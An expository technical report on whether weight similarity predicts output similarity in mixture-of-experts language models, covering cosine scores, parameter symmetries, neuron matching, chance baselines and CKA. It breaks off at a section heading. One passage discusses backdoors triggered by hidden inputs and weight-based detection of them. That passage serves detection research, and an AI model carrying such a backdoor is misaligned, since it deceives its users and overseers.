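# Weight similarity and output similarity in neural networks: when parameters alone show how a network behaves

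## Experts, neurons and two ways to compare them

A trained neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. The weights stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, and the outputs change. Two parts of a network can therefore be compared by their weights, or by running both on the same text and comparing their outputs. Comparing weights is quick and needs no text, but comparing outputs comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by behaviour. It is unsettled how far comparing weights can replace comparing outputs. Much of the evidence comes from mixture-of-experts language models, where each layer contains many parts of identical shape that can be compared directly.

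### The feed-forward block and its neurons

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A sequence of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are feed-forward blocks.

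The original feed-forward block had two matrices. It multiplied the vector by one of them, set negative results to zero, and multiplied by the other. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix and found that several of them predicted missing text better, though Shazeer could offer no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". Many language models have since adopted the three-matrix form:

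Expert(x) = W_down(W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x))

Here x is the token's vector. W_gate and W_up each turn x into a list of numbers, one for each hidden unit. Act is a fixed function applied to each number separately. A common choice is SiLU, which maps z to z/(1 + e^(−z)), so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and strongly negative ones come out close to zero. The sign ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. W_gate therefore controls which hidden units are active, W_up sets how strongly and with what sign each active unit contributes, and W_down holds the vectors that the units add to the output.

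A neuron is one hidden unit with all the weights that belong to it: row i of W_gate, row i of W_up and column i of W_down. Write these as gᵢ, uᵢ and dᵢ, and write gᵢ·x for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The block is then a plain sum with one term for each neuron:

Expert(x) = Act(g₁·x)(u₁·x) d₁ + Act(g₂·x)(u₂·x) d₂ + …

Suppose that for some token gᵢ·x is 2 and uᵢ·x is 3. SiLU turns the 2 into about 1.76, so the neuron adds about 5.3 times dᵢ to the output. If gᵢ·x were −4 instead, the neuron would add only about −0.2 times dᵢ. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, use this sum to measure each neuron's contribution. The activation alone is a poor guide to that contribution, because a strongly active neuron with a very short dᵢ still adds little. Kim and Hwang (2026), in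 *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data*, call a neuron a channel.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee write in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that this design has become the dominant choice for scaling up language models. It is attractive because it lets a model hold many more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token.

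The selection is the job of the router, a small matrix W_r with one row per expert. Multiplying W_r by x gives each expert a score. The layer keeps the k highest scores, a step known as top-k selection, and turns them into positive weights that add up to one by means of the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The output is the weighted sum

y = p₁ Expert₁(x) + p₂ Expert₂(x) + …

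in which pₑ is zero for every expert outside the top k. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k equal to 2, the weights come to 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts do not run at all.

Mixtral, an open-weight model described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two of them per token, so a token passes through only 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. Each expert has 14,336 neurons and works on vectors of 4,096 numbers, which gives it about 176 million parameters. Later models use more and smaller experts. *Tying the Loop*, a paper on sharing experts between layers, lists 128 per layer for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. In the Qwen3 model that Kim and Hwang tested, a token goes to eight experts of 768 neurons each, or 6,144 neurons per layer.

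### Cosine similarity

Researchers usually score likeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, both have length 3, and the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Replace b by (2, −2, 1) and the dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so the cosine carries no information about size.

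To compare two matrices by cosine similarity, researchers first flatten each one, writing out all its entries as a single long vector. Flattening one matrix of a Mixtral expert gives a vector of 58.7 million numbers, and the usual measure of weight similarity is the cosine between two such vectors. Output similarity can use the same formula to compare the vectors that two experts produce for the same token, averaging the score over many tokens.

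### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a network's parameters without running any input through the network. Dynamic analysis examines the activations or outputs the network produces on given inputs. The terms come from software engineering, where static analysis means inspecting a program without executing it. Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, argued that the two can often complement each other. Static analysis of a program can sometimes prove that a property holds for every possible input, but a cosine between two weight matrices provides no such proof.

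*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made this report's question explicit. Lo and colleagues compared the experts of three models, Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, first by their weights and then by their outputs on text. To compare outputs, they switched on every expert in a layer, because the router would otherwise have left most of them unused. They concluded that measuring the similarity of weight matrices is "to some extent, equivalent" to measuring the average similarity of outputs. The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

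The claim is about the average over many tokens, and Lo and colleagues recommend looking at outputs for detail on single tokens. The claim is also qualified by "to some extent", which doesn't specify what has to match. On a strong reading, a weight cosine of 0.3 would go with an output cosine near 0.3. On a weaker one, only the order has to agree, so the pairs of experts with the most similar weights are also the pairs with the most similar outputs. Even the weaker relationship would help someone choose which experts to merge.

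Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, reported the opposite for a small model of about 130 million parameters. Across seven training settings, the overlap between experts' weights did not correlate significantly with the overlap between their outputs, and Kim concluded that the two are largely independent.

### Why the answer matters

Comparing weights takes little compute. Mixtral has 28 pairs of experts in each layer and 896 in all, and computing the cosine for every pair takes about 160 billion multiplications, roughly what the model needs to process a dozen tokens. Scoring single experts from their weights is also fast. In *AIMER*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked all of a model's experts this way in about two seconds or less, while a method that runs text took between 0.75 and 2.96 hours. But a dynamic comparison on a thousand tokens also takes little compute, so saving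 compute would hardly be enough to make the question interesting.

The choice of text matters more, because activations depend on it. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons of six models by their contribution on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. The selected neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15–24% between samples from different domains, where random selection would give about 6%. Running only mathematical text through the model would therefore produce a largely different list of important neurons than running medical text.

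Whole experts show the effect more weakly. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses activations to pick the eight most important experts in each layer, and 22–30% of the picks changed with the domain of the text. However, changing about a quarter of the selected experts moved the final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Both experiments measure which components are important on a given text. A separate test is needed to find out whether the similarity between two components changes as much from text to text.

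A sample of text may also fail to bring out some of a network's behaviour. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, point out that methods based on activations can easily miss a backdoor unless the investigator already knows the trigger. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone has found the trigger. This is an argument for examining weights, but only a weak argument for using any particular weight score. A cosine over 58.7 million numbers may barely change when a few of them encode a backdoor, and it also counts differences that would not affect the network's behaviour on any real text.

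### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Even if weight similarity and output similarity agreed perfectly, they would show only whether two components are similar, not what each component does or what the whole network does.

We can measure how similar two experts are without knowing what either one does. If two experts have identical weights, the cosine similarity of their weights is 1 and they give the same output on every input, but the score would be the same whether both handle French verbs or both handle Python indentation.

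Finding out what an expert does takes other evidence, such as which inputs the router sends to it. Jiang and colleagues examined routing in Mixtral and found no obvious pattern by topic. The router spread biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific preprints over the experts in much the same way, and only a synthetic mathematics dataset differed slightly. The patterns they found were closer to syntax. For example, indentation in code went to the same experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* instead examines which words an expert's output makes more likely. The answer also depends on whether the unit studied is an expert or a neuron. Zhou and colleagues found clear differences between domains among neurons, which were spread over experts that each serve several domains.

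Similarity between components can mislead because a network's behavior depends on how they combine. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examines models made by merging the weights of others, in which the router often selects different experts for a token than it did before the merge. The experts that entered the selection produced outputs almost unrelated to those of the experts that left it, with an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.10 for the best match. Comparing only these experts would suggest a large change in the layer's output, but the direction of that output hardly changed. The combined outputs of the old and new selections had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.98. Part of this agreement comes from experts that belong to both selections. Random substitutes with the same overlap and router weights also scored fairly high, though 0.11 to 0.15 lower than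 the real selections.

Attempts to answer the question about the whole network from weights alone are at an early stage. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of other networks, aiming to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. The networks they examined had about 2,000 parameters each, while a single Mixtral expert has nearly 90,000 times as many.

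## What it means for two sets of weights to be similar

The cosine of two flattened matrices multiplies only entries in the same position. Because each neuron has its own row or column, the score compares neuron 1 of one expert with neuron 1 of the other, and so on. When all these rows or columns have the same norm, the flattened cosine is the average of the neuron-by-neuron cosines. Otherwise, pairs with larger norms count for more.

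The cosine between flattened weights depends on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. For example, a toy expert might have two inputs and two neurons. In neuron 1 the gate row, the up row and the down column are all (1, 0), and in neuron 2 they are all (0, 1). Each of the three matrices then flattens to (1, 0, 0, 1), and an exact copy has a cosine of 1 with the original. Swapping the copy's two neurons, with each gate row, up row and down column moved together, makes each of its matrices flatten to (0, 1, 1, 0), and all three cosines drop to 0. The output stays the same because it is a sum with one term per neuron. For the input (2, 3), both versions give about (3.5, 8.6). Two experts can therefore have a flattened cosine of 0 whether they are unrelated or compute the same function.

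### Changes that leave an expert's output the same

A change to the weights that preserves the output for every possible input is a symmetry. Reordering the neurons is one example. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states that in a gated block, the gate rows, up rows and down columns must all be reordered in the same way. The 14,336 neurons in each Mixtral expert can be ordered in so many ways that the count has more than 53,000 digits, and every ordering gives the same output. If we swap only the up rows of the toy expert, the output for (2, 3) changes to about (5.3, 5.7). In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) conjecture that, in general, the gate rows cannot be reordered without changing the output unless the up rows are reordered in the same way, but they do not prove it.

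The other symmetry rescales single neurons. A neuron adds Act(g·x)(u·x)d to the output, so multiplying its up row u by a number c and its down column d by 1/c leaves the output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) allows any nonzero c, chosen separately for each neuron, including c = −1, which flips the signs of both u and d.

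Sign flips lower the cosine the most. Suppose that an expert's up rows all have the same length, and so do its down columns. Flipping the signs of the up row and down column in half of its neurons leaves the function exactly the same. But the flipped neurons now have a cosine of −1 with the originals, which cancels the cosine of 1 from the unchanged neurons, so the up matrices have a cosine of 0 and so do the down matrices. The gate matrices still have a cosine of 1. Positive scaling has a smaller effect. For example, multiplying half of the up rows by 10 lowers the cosine of the up matrices only to 0.77.

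Training also tends to limit positive scaling. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes c towards one size because the penalty for a given neuron is smallest when u and d have equal lengths. It doesn't affect the sign, because u and d incur the same penalty as −u and −d. Two experts that started from independent random weights and learned the same neuron would agree on its sign only half the time.

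Some compression tools also rescale paired weights after training, as a routine step that preserves the function, Bum Jun Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Kim rescaled the attention weights of a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then ranked its attention heads (parallel units of the attention part) by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the error responds to small changes in the weights. The rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%. Gradient size, like cosine similarity, depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights represents the function.

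The gate row cannot be freely rescaled in this way when the activation is SiLU. Doubling the gate row doubles the number z that enters the activation. When z goes from 1 to 2, SiLU(z) goes from 0.73 to 1.76, which is 2.4 times as large. When z goes from −1 to −2, SiLU(z) goes from −0.27 to −0.24, which is only 0.9 times as large. No fixed factor elsewhere in the neuron can undo both changes. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, doubling a positive input doubles the result, so halving the down column would compensate. The length of a SiLU gate row therefore affects what the neuron computes, but the cosine does not depend on it, so gate rows g and 2g have a cosine of 1 even though they behave differently.

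### When equal functions imply equal weights

If reordering and rescaling were the only ways for different weights to compute the same function, an analyst could undo both, and any remaining difference in the weights would mean that the networks behave differently on at least some input. This is nearly true of networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights except for reordering and sign flips.

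ReLU networks have more coincidences, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an example with two inputs and three neurons. The functions

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

are equal for every input; at (0, 0), for instance, both give −6. The input weights of one are the exact negatives of the other's, so their cosine is −1, and no reordering or positive scaling turns one set into the other. In deeper networks such coincidences can involve several layers at once, according to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026).

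Many weight settings provably avoid these coincidences. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes a 2020 result by Phuong and Lampert for ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that for a whole region of weight settings, the function determines the weights up to reordering and positive scaling, provided certain exceptional settings are left out of the comparison. Grillo and Montúfar proved that such a region exists for every ReLU network shape with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer, even when all other settings are included in the comparison. But they also constructed regions where the weights can vary continuously in ways other than scaling without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous. The "most" in their title refers to network shapes, and the theorem doesn't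 show which kind of region a particular trained network lies in.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives a result closer to practice, because it requires the two functions to agree only on a given set of inputs. However, its conditions on the weights are strict, and all these theorems require exact agreement. The outputs of two experts that someone wants to merge usually agree only approximately on ordinary text, so these theorems don't guarantee that the experts' weights are close.

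The theorems also concern tanh and ReLU networks, not gated experts with SiLU. The list of symmetries above is incomplete for these experts in at least one special case, because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) also equals z. Suppose two neurons have gate rows g and −g, the same up row u, and down columns d and −d. Together they add (g·x)(u·x)d to the output. Swapping g and u leaves this expression unchanged, so a pair with gate rows u and −u, the shared up row g, and the same down columns computes the same function. Training is unlikely to produce such a pair exactly, though it might come close.

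### Symmetries of the whole layer

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes other weight changes that preserve the output when a router chooses among experts. Reordering the experts has no effect if the router's rows move with them. Adding the same vector to every router row also has no effect, because it shifts all the scores for a token by the same amount, which changes neither the top-k selection nor the softmax weights. If the layer uses only one expert per token, multiplying the whole router by a positive number doesn't change the output either, since the chosen expert always gets a weight of 1.

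The shared vector makes cosines between router rows unreliable. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96, but the layer behaves exactly as before. Tran and colleagues remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average row before they compare routers.

Tran and colleagues also prove a converse for layers that use two or more experts per token. If two such layers compute the same function, then under their assumptions the layers have the same number of experts, their routers agree up to reordering and a shared vector, and matched experts give the same output on the inputs the router sends them. One assumption is that any two experts within a layer differ at inputs arbitrarily close to every point, which they acknowledge is not true of ReLU networks in general. The result does not cover the experts' weights,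 because the proof treats each expert as a black box. It also does not constrain an expert's output on inputs that the router sends elsewhere.

### Matching neurons before comparing them

Neuron matching tries to undo the arbitrary order of the neurons. For two experts with n neurons each, we score every pair made of one neuron from each expert, which fills an n × n table. We then pick n entries, one from each row and one from each column, so that their total is as large as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows with n³, which is 2.8 billion for 1,408 neurons and 2.9 trillion for Mixtral's 14,336.

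*Git Re-Basin* (2022) applies the idea to entire networks, scoring pairs of neurons by either their weights or their activations. Matching by weights needs no input data, but a deep network is harder to match than a single block because reordering one layer rearranges the inputs of the next. No known efficient method solves this problem exactly for more than two layers, so the algorithm adjusts one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Experts in the same layer of the same model avoid this complication because they take the same input vector and contribute to the same output vector, so only their neurons need matching. For separately trained models, Li and Shen first estimate a rotation between the two models' token vectors, since each model may encode the same information along different directions.

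For a gated expert, the score of a pair should draw on everything that belongs to the neuron. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one long vector before matching, though for simpler networks without gates. The equivalent score for neuron i of one gated expert and neuron j of another is

gᵢ·g′ⱼ + uᵢ·u′ⱼ + dᵢ·d′ⱼ

This accounts for the order of the neurons but not for the signs of their vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, a neuron scores 3 with an exact copy and −1 with a copy whose up and down vectors have flipped signs, although both copies do the same thing. Replacing the last two terms with the product (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(dᵢ·d′ⱼ) fixes this because the factors c and 1/c cancel. Li and Shen similarly compare attention heads using products of matrices in which the arbitrary factors cancel.

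An expert's three matrices must share one order, so they should be matched jointly rather than separately. In the altered version of the toy expert, only the up rows were swapped. Separate matching pairs every row and column perfectly and gives a cosine of 1 for all three matrices, yet for the input (2, 3) one expert outputs (3.5, 8.6) and the other (5.3, 5.7). Joint matching keeps the original order and gives cosines of 1, 0 and 1 for gate, up and down, which correctly shows that the difference is in the up matrix.

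Zhu and colleagues used this requirement to test whether two models share an origin. They matched the two models' neurons once by their gate values on text and once by their up values, and checked whether the two matchings agreed. Agreement was about at chance level across 141 pairs of independently trained models, and overwhelming for related models. So when experts are unrelated, separate matching will typically put the gate and up rows in different orders, and the resulting cosines are then computed on a reordered expert that no longer computes the original function. Lo and colleagues reordered the three matrices separately, so their similarities after reordering are upper limits on what joint matching could achieve. A high score could therefore be an artefact of separate matching, though a low score is still informative.

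### Scores that ignore neuron order

Another approach compares weight matrices without matching their neurons. If W has one row wᵢ per neuron, WᵀW is the sum of the matrices wᵢᵀwᵢ, in which each entry is the product of two of the neuron's weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does flipping the sign of a row, because the two minus signs cancel. Tran and colleagues use the distance between such sums to pair the experts of one model with those of another, then match the neurons within each pair.

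Comparing WᵀW also hides some real differences. Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same WᵀW as rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), but an activation applied to each neuron separately makes these different functions. CKA, a score that people usually apply to activations, has a related problem. *DOCS* (2025) shows that linear CKA, applied to weights, gives the same value for every pair of orthogonal matrices (square matrices whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other), however different they are. WᵀW also still changes when up rows are rescaled. Computing it separately for the gate and up matrices loses track of which gate row goes with which up row, so the toy expert and its altered version would again look identical.

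A weight score can avoid all of these problems for one simplified kind of network, a gated block without its activation function. Such a block computes a sum of terms (g·x)(u·x)d, which is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) merges different ways of writing the same polynomial, then compares blocks by their coefficients. Two blocks match if and only if they compute the same function. The method doesn't apply directly to real experts because they use the SiLU activation function.

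### Chance levels

A similarity score means little unless we know what score unrelated weights would get. For two vectors with D entries and uniformly random directions, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√D. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives this along with the exact distribution. A 4,096 by 14,336 Mixtral matrix has 58.7 million entries, so the standard deviation is 0.00013. For DeepSeekMoE's 2,048 by 1,408 matrices, it is 0.0006.

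These spreads are so narrow that almost any departure from randomness stands out. A cosine of 0.01 between two Mixtral matrices is 77 standard deviations from zero, but the experts would hardly be similar in any useful sense. Even without any similarity between individual neurons, the cosine would be about 0.01 if the weights in both matrices had a mean one tenth as large as their standard deviation.

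Matching raises the chance level because it selects pairings with high scores. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (Lifshits and Tadevosian, 2021) gives the standard approximation for the largest of m random draws from a bell curve, and shows that the average score per pair in the best one-to-one assignment grows at the same rate. For a neuron with 1,408 random candidates, the largest draw is about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Each row has 2,048 entries, so the cosine between two random rows has a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022, and the best random partner has a cosine of about 0.07. A one-to-one assignment does slightly worse because two neurons can't share a partner, but even picking partners one neuron at a time gives an average of about 0.067. For Mixtral's dimensions, the best random partner scores about 0.06.

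Two unrelated matrices of DeepSeekMoE's size would score near 0 before matching and near 0.07 after it. The matched score is more than 100 standard deviations above 0, using the spread for unmatched matrices, and a careless reader would mistake it for strong evidence of hidden similarity. Allowing sign flips gives each neuron twice as many candidates and raises the matched score to about 0.08. Matching on gate, up and down weights together lowers it to about 0.04, because longer vectors are less likely to be similar by chance. This is another reason to match on all three together.

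The chance level for WᵀW is higher still. If the rows of each W are random and of equal length, the cosine between two WᵀW matrices is about n/(n + p), where n is the number of neurons and p the number of inputs. This is 0.41 for DeepSeekMoE's dimensions and 0.78 for Mixtral's, so a score that looks like close agreement can be due to chance.

Unrelated weights can look redundant by chance. *PuzzleMoE* (Zhao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares experts weight by weight, ignoring signs, and counts two weights as similar if their sizes differ by less than a chosen fraction of the sum of those sizes. At a fraction of 0.2, the larger weight must be less than 1.5 times the smaller, and the paper's formula for independent weights drawn from a bell curve predicts that 25% of pairs will qualify. The measured shares in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE closely followed the formula over a wide range of thresholds.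 The paper describes this as substantial redundancy between experts, but unrelated experts would match the formula too.

Real weights are not perfectly random, so a baseline made from the weights is safer than one calculated from a formula. Zhu and colleagues shuffled one model's neurons and embedding dimensions 99 times and recomputed the distance between the two models' weights each time. The shuffled copies keep every weight value, including any shared offset, and lose only the correspondence between positions. Four independently trained models looked no closer to Llama 2 than their shuffled versions did, while four models derived from Llama 2 were closer to it than all 99 of their shuffled versions. Earlier researchers had dismissed the raw distance as unreliable for this purpose, but the shuffled baseline made it usable.

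Shuffling the neurons alone would give no baseline for WᵀW, because WᵀW doesn't depend on their order. With the raw distance, the procedure detects only similarity between neurons in the same position, so an expert and a reordered copy of it would look unrelated. It detects common ancestry very well, because further training usually leaves neurons in their positions. But models with common ancestry can still behave differently. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token predictions than the independently trained model Amber did.

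## What it means for two sets of outputs to be similar

Running two experts on the same text gives a pair of output vectors for every token. "Average output similarity" can refer to several ways of turning those pairs into one number, and the same two experts can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another. Here, f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the experts' outputs on a token's vector x, before the router's weights scale them, and c(x) is the cosine between those outputs.

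### Five scores that share a name

The plainest score is the mean per-token cosine, which is the average of c(x) over all tokens. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, use it to measure redundancy in a whole layer of N experts. For each token they average over every pair of experts,

2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j,

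and then they average over tokens. Every token counts equally, however large or small the outputs are.

Angular similarity puts the angle between the outputs on a scale from 0 to 1:

1 − arccos(c)/π

Outputs that point in the same direction score 1, outputs at right angles score 0.5, and outputs that point in opposite directions score 0. A cosine of 0.3 becomes about 0.60, so someone who mistook the score for a cosine would think the experts far more alike than they are.

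The mean squared cosine is the average of c(x)², so it doesn't depend on the sign of c(x). Suppose two experts give identical outputs on half of the tokens and exactly opposite outputs on the other half. Their mean cosine is 0 and their mean angular similarity is 0.5, the same as for unrelated experts, but their mean squared cosine is 1. Kim's *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* uses squared overlaps.

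Another option is to average each expert's outputs first and compare the averages. If m₁ is the mean of f₁(x) over all tokens and m₂ the mean of f₂(x), the score is the distance ‖m₁ − m₂‖. HC-SMoE, a method for merging experts, groups them by their average outputs. Comparing averages requires storing only one vector per expert, but two experts whose outputs both average to zero have a distance of 0 even if their outputs differ on every token.

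The remaining score, CKA, compares how each expert's outputs for different tokens relate to one another. It needs a longer explanation, and the example below already shows how much the simpler scores can differ.

### A constant that both experts add

Suppose f₁(x) = μ + a(x) and f₂(x) = μ + b(x). The vector μ is the same for every token and has squared length 4. The parts a(x) and b(x) have squared length 1, average to zero, vary independently and are at right angles to μ. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a(x)·b(x) is nearly always close to 0, so the dot product of the two outputs is about 4. Both outputs have squared length 5, so their cosine is about 4/5, or 0.8.

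Now subtract each expert's mean output before comparing. What remains is a(x) and b(x), and their centred correlation,

average of a(x)·b(x) / √(average of ‖a(x)‖² × average of ‖b(x)‖²),

is 0. The experts share a constant and respond to the text in unrelated ways.

| Score | Unrelated outputs with zero mean, in d dimensions | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | about 0.80 |
| Mean angular similarity | 0.5 | about 0.80 |
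| Mean squared cosine | about 1/d | about 0.64 |
| Distance between means | 0 | 0 |
| Centred correlation | 0 | 0 |
| CKA, given enough tokens | near 0 | near 0 |

The cosine of 0.8 includes the shared constant μ, which is a real part of both outputs, while the value of 0 leaves it out. Deleting expert 1 causes an average squared error of 5 in its output, and replacing it with expert 2 reduces the error to 2. However, replacing it with μ alone reduces the error to 1. The cosine of 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that expert 2 has learned what expert 1 has.

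To detect the constant, one can pair expert 1's output on one token with expert 2's output on a different token and average the cosine over many such pairs. In the example the average is again 0.8, so none of the similarity depends on the experts receiving the same token.

Published averages suggest that experts in some models have little constant output in common. If a shared constant made up a fraction s of every expert's squared output length, and the rest were unrelated, the mean cosine would be s. Omi and colleagues trained two models with 32 experts per layer, of 627 million and 3.14 billion parameters. The lowest scores they report are 0.0255 and 0.0241 with a standard method for balancing the load between experts, and 0.0044 and 0.0028 with their own method. Under these assumptions, a constant would account for less than 3% of the squared length. But a low average over all pairs doesn't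 rule out duplicates. With 32 experts there are 496 pairs, and if 12 of those pairs were exact copies and the others unrelated, the average would be only 0.024.

One very large coordinate can have the same effect as a shared constant. If two experts' outputs each have 2,048 independent entries of about size 1, except for one coordinate that is 50 in both, their cosine is about 2,500/(2,500 + 2,047), or 0.55, entirely because of that coordinate. Subtracting the mean removes this effect if the value is always 50, but not if it rises and falls together in both experts from token to token. In that case the experts do respond alike, but in only one of the 2,048 coordinates. Recomputing the cosine without the largest coordinates would show this.

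### High dimensions and low cosines

The cosine of two random outputs on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, the same as for random weight vectors of that length. Averaging over 10,000 independent tokens reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0002. The mean squared cosine stays near 1/2,048 however many tokens are averaged, because squares are never negative and so can't cancel out. Real outputs use some directions more than others, which raises both chance levels, so comparing outputs on mismatched tokens again gives a safer baseline than a formula.

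Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Expert*, reject the plain cosine because it approaches zero in high dimensions. This objection is weak because high dimensions make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular but don't push related vectors apart. If two outputs share half of their squared length and the rest is unrelated, their cosine is about 0.5 in both 200 and 2,000 dimensions. A small shared part is also easier to detect in high dimensions, because the cosines of unrelated vectors cluster more tightly around zero.

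In *FastMMoE*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied InternVL3.5, a model that reads images as well as text, and found that its experts' outputs for image tokens had cosines near zero in most layers. They then projected the outputs from 2,048 dimensions onto 32 principal components, the directions in which the outputs vary most, and the cosines rose to between 0.05 and 0.14. They suggest that the experts share some meaning in this smaller space. But the cosine of two random vectors of 32 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.18, so values of this size can be distinguished from chance only if they remain after averaging over many tokens.

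### What CKA compares

To compute CKA, we run T tokens through an expert, subtract the mean output, and fill a T × T table K whose entry for tokens s and t is the dot product of the expert's outputs for them. A second table L does the same for the other expert. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

CKA = Σ KₛₜLₛₜ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

summed over all s and t, where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is the cosine between the two flattened tables, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) explains. If each expert produced a single number per token, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two series of numbers.

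CKA became popular after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied it to neural networks. It could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which several older scores could not. Such networks share no coordinates, so a useful score has to ignore rotations. CKA does, because rotating all of a network's outputs leaves every dot product in its table unchanged.

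Two experts in the same layer share a coordinate system, because the model adds their outputs to the same token vector. If expert 2 always produces expert 1's output rotated by 90 degrees, CKA is 1 but the cosine is 0 on every token, and neither expert could replace the other. CKA is also 1 if expert 2 always produces the negative of expert 1's output. So a high CKA shows that two experts distinguish tokens in the same way, but not that they have the same effect on the model.

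With few tokens, CKA is also high for unrelated outputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both sets of outputs have P dimensions and N tokens, the expected score is about

P / (P + N + 1)

For experts with 2,048-dimensional outputs, the chance level is 0.67 with 1,000 tokens and 0.02 with 100,000. The formula assumes that all dimensions vary equally and independently, so outputs concentrated in fewer directions have a lower chance level. The inflation comes from the diagonal of each table, where each token's output is compared with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both tables even if the experts have nothing in common.

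Debiased CKA corrects for these self-comparisons and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare brain recordings from people looking at images with the activations of image networks. When they shuffled the recordings to break the match with the images, standard CKA fell only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for the other, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same inflation in tests of whether one language model derives from another, which often involve few texts and wide activations.

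The correction works well with enough data. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 samples and up to 2,048 dimensions, for which Murphy and colleagues' formula gives a chance level of up to 0.08. After debiasing, shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) estimated the chance level by shuffling and got nearly the same result as the debiasing formula. Shuffling also works for scores that have no debiasing formula. Some bias remains even in corrected CKA, according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), which proposes a related distance with an unbiased estimator.

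### How CKA can mislead with plenty of data

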